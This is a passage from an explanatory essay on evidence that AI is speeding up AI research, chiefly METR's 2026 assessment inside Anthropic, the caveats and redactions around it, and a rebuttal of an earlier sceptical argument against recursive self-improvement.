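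Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts mislead people about ordinary work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and AI can handle only much shorter ones. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could finish with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. The objection is serious because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark, and companies train their models on such tasks. Four months is a short period, but METR's own results show the same gap. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

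METR forecast in a 2025 paper that AI would be able to complete a month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). At the current pace, AI would reach that point around September 2027. That date is a reasonable extrapolation for programming with clear tests, but research also needs judgement, and nobody has a long enough trend line for that to extrapolate from.

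### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

No one can tell from public models whether AI is speeding up AI research, because companies use their best systems internally first. Anthropic therefore let METR's staff work inside the company for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and they interviewed researchers. METR published the results on 5 November.

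The main evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI, perhaps 80%, though it calls that figure very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's progress without AI would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think these factors could explain why it lasted.

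Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show other companies how to go faster.

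The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's cautions: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

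In informal polls, Anthropic's own staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it could still be consistent with a doubling. By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next could easily make up the other 45%.

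When a graph has few points, a single jump can look like a steeper line, which would mean a change of pace. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one step up at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. The three newer internal models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. Before those scores were public, Todd had preferred explanations other than AI-driven research in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* One was that Anthropic had built a much bigger model, which would bring future progress forward once and couldn't be repeated at the same rate. METR's data weaken that explanation but don't quite exclude it.

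Evidence of recursive self-improvement would need to show more than one change of slope, because the graph would look the same so far if AI had doubled researchers' productivity once and then provided no further gains. In an intelligence explosion, the line would keep bending upwards as each better model sped up the research. Ord's warning about local measurements applies to a single bend. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about this several times.

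Anthropic set a warning line at the point where AI lets it make two years' progress in one, and said in August that its models hadn't reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the line. If so, the company with the best view of the acceleration was slow to recognise it, which suggests that even a smooth curve may not provide a clear warning.

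### The case that nothing had happened

A year earlier, a sceptic could still argue that the feedback loop was only theoretical. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi argued that sixty years after Good's paper, there was still no recorded case of sustained self-improvement. Attempts had produced modest gains over one or two rounds and then stalled. People had devised every major advance in AI design, and performance had followed smooth curves that depended on how much computing power people chose to use.

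Part of this still holds. Nobody has shown an AI that redesigns itself without people, and METR was told that Anthropic's research advances mainly with AI as an assistant. But Good's loop can also run with people involved. If METR is right, AI was responsible for a large share of one company's progress within a year of El Louadi's paper, and the speed-up had begun about a month before he finished it.

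El Louadi's other evidence was that yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that goes from 44% to 60% removes 29% of its errors, and one that goes from 88% to 91.6% removes 30%, though its gain in points is less than a quarter as large. El Louadi's graph would have shown a slowdown even if models had kept removing the same share of their errors every year.

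His claim that progress came from spending on computing power now looks doubtful as well. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to models' growing abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a model of given ability to about a sixth of the previous year's level.

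This matters because an explosion in software would have to come from better algorithms. If most progress had come from bigger training runs, faster research alone would have achieved little. Kaplan's account suggests otherwise, but he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow the loop. Anthropic had more chips every year while its algorithms were improving, so we can't tell from its record how fast the algorithms would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.
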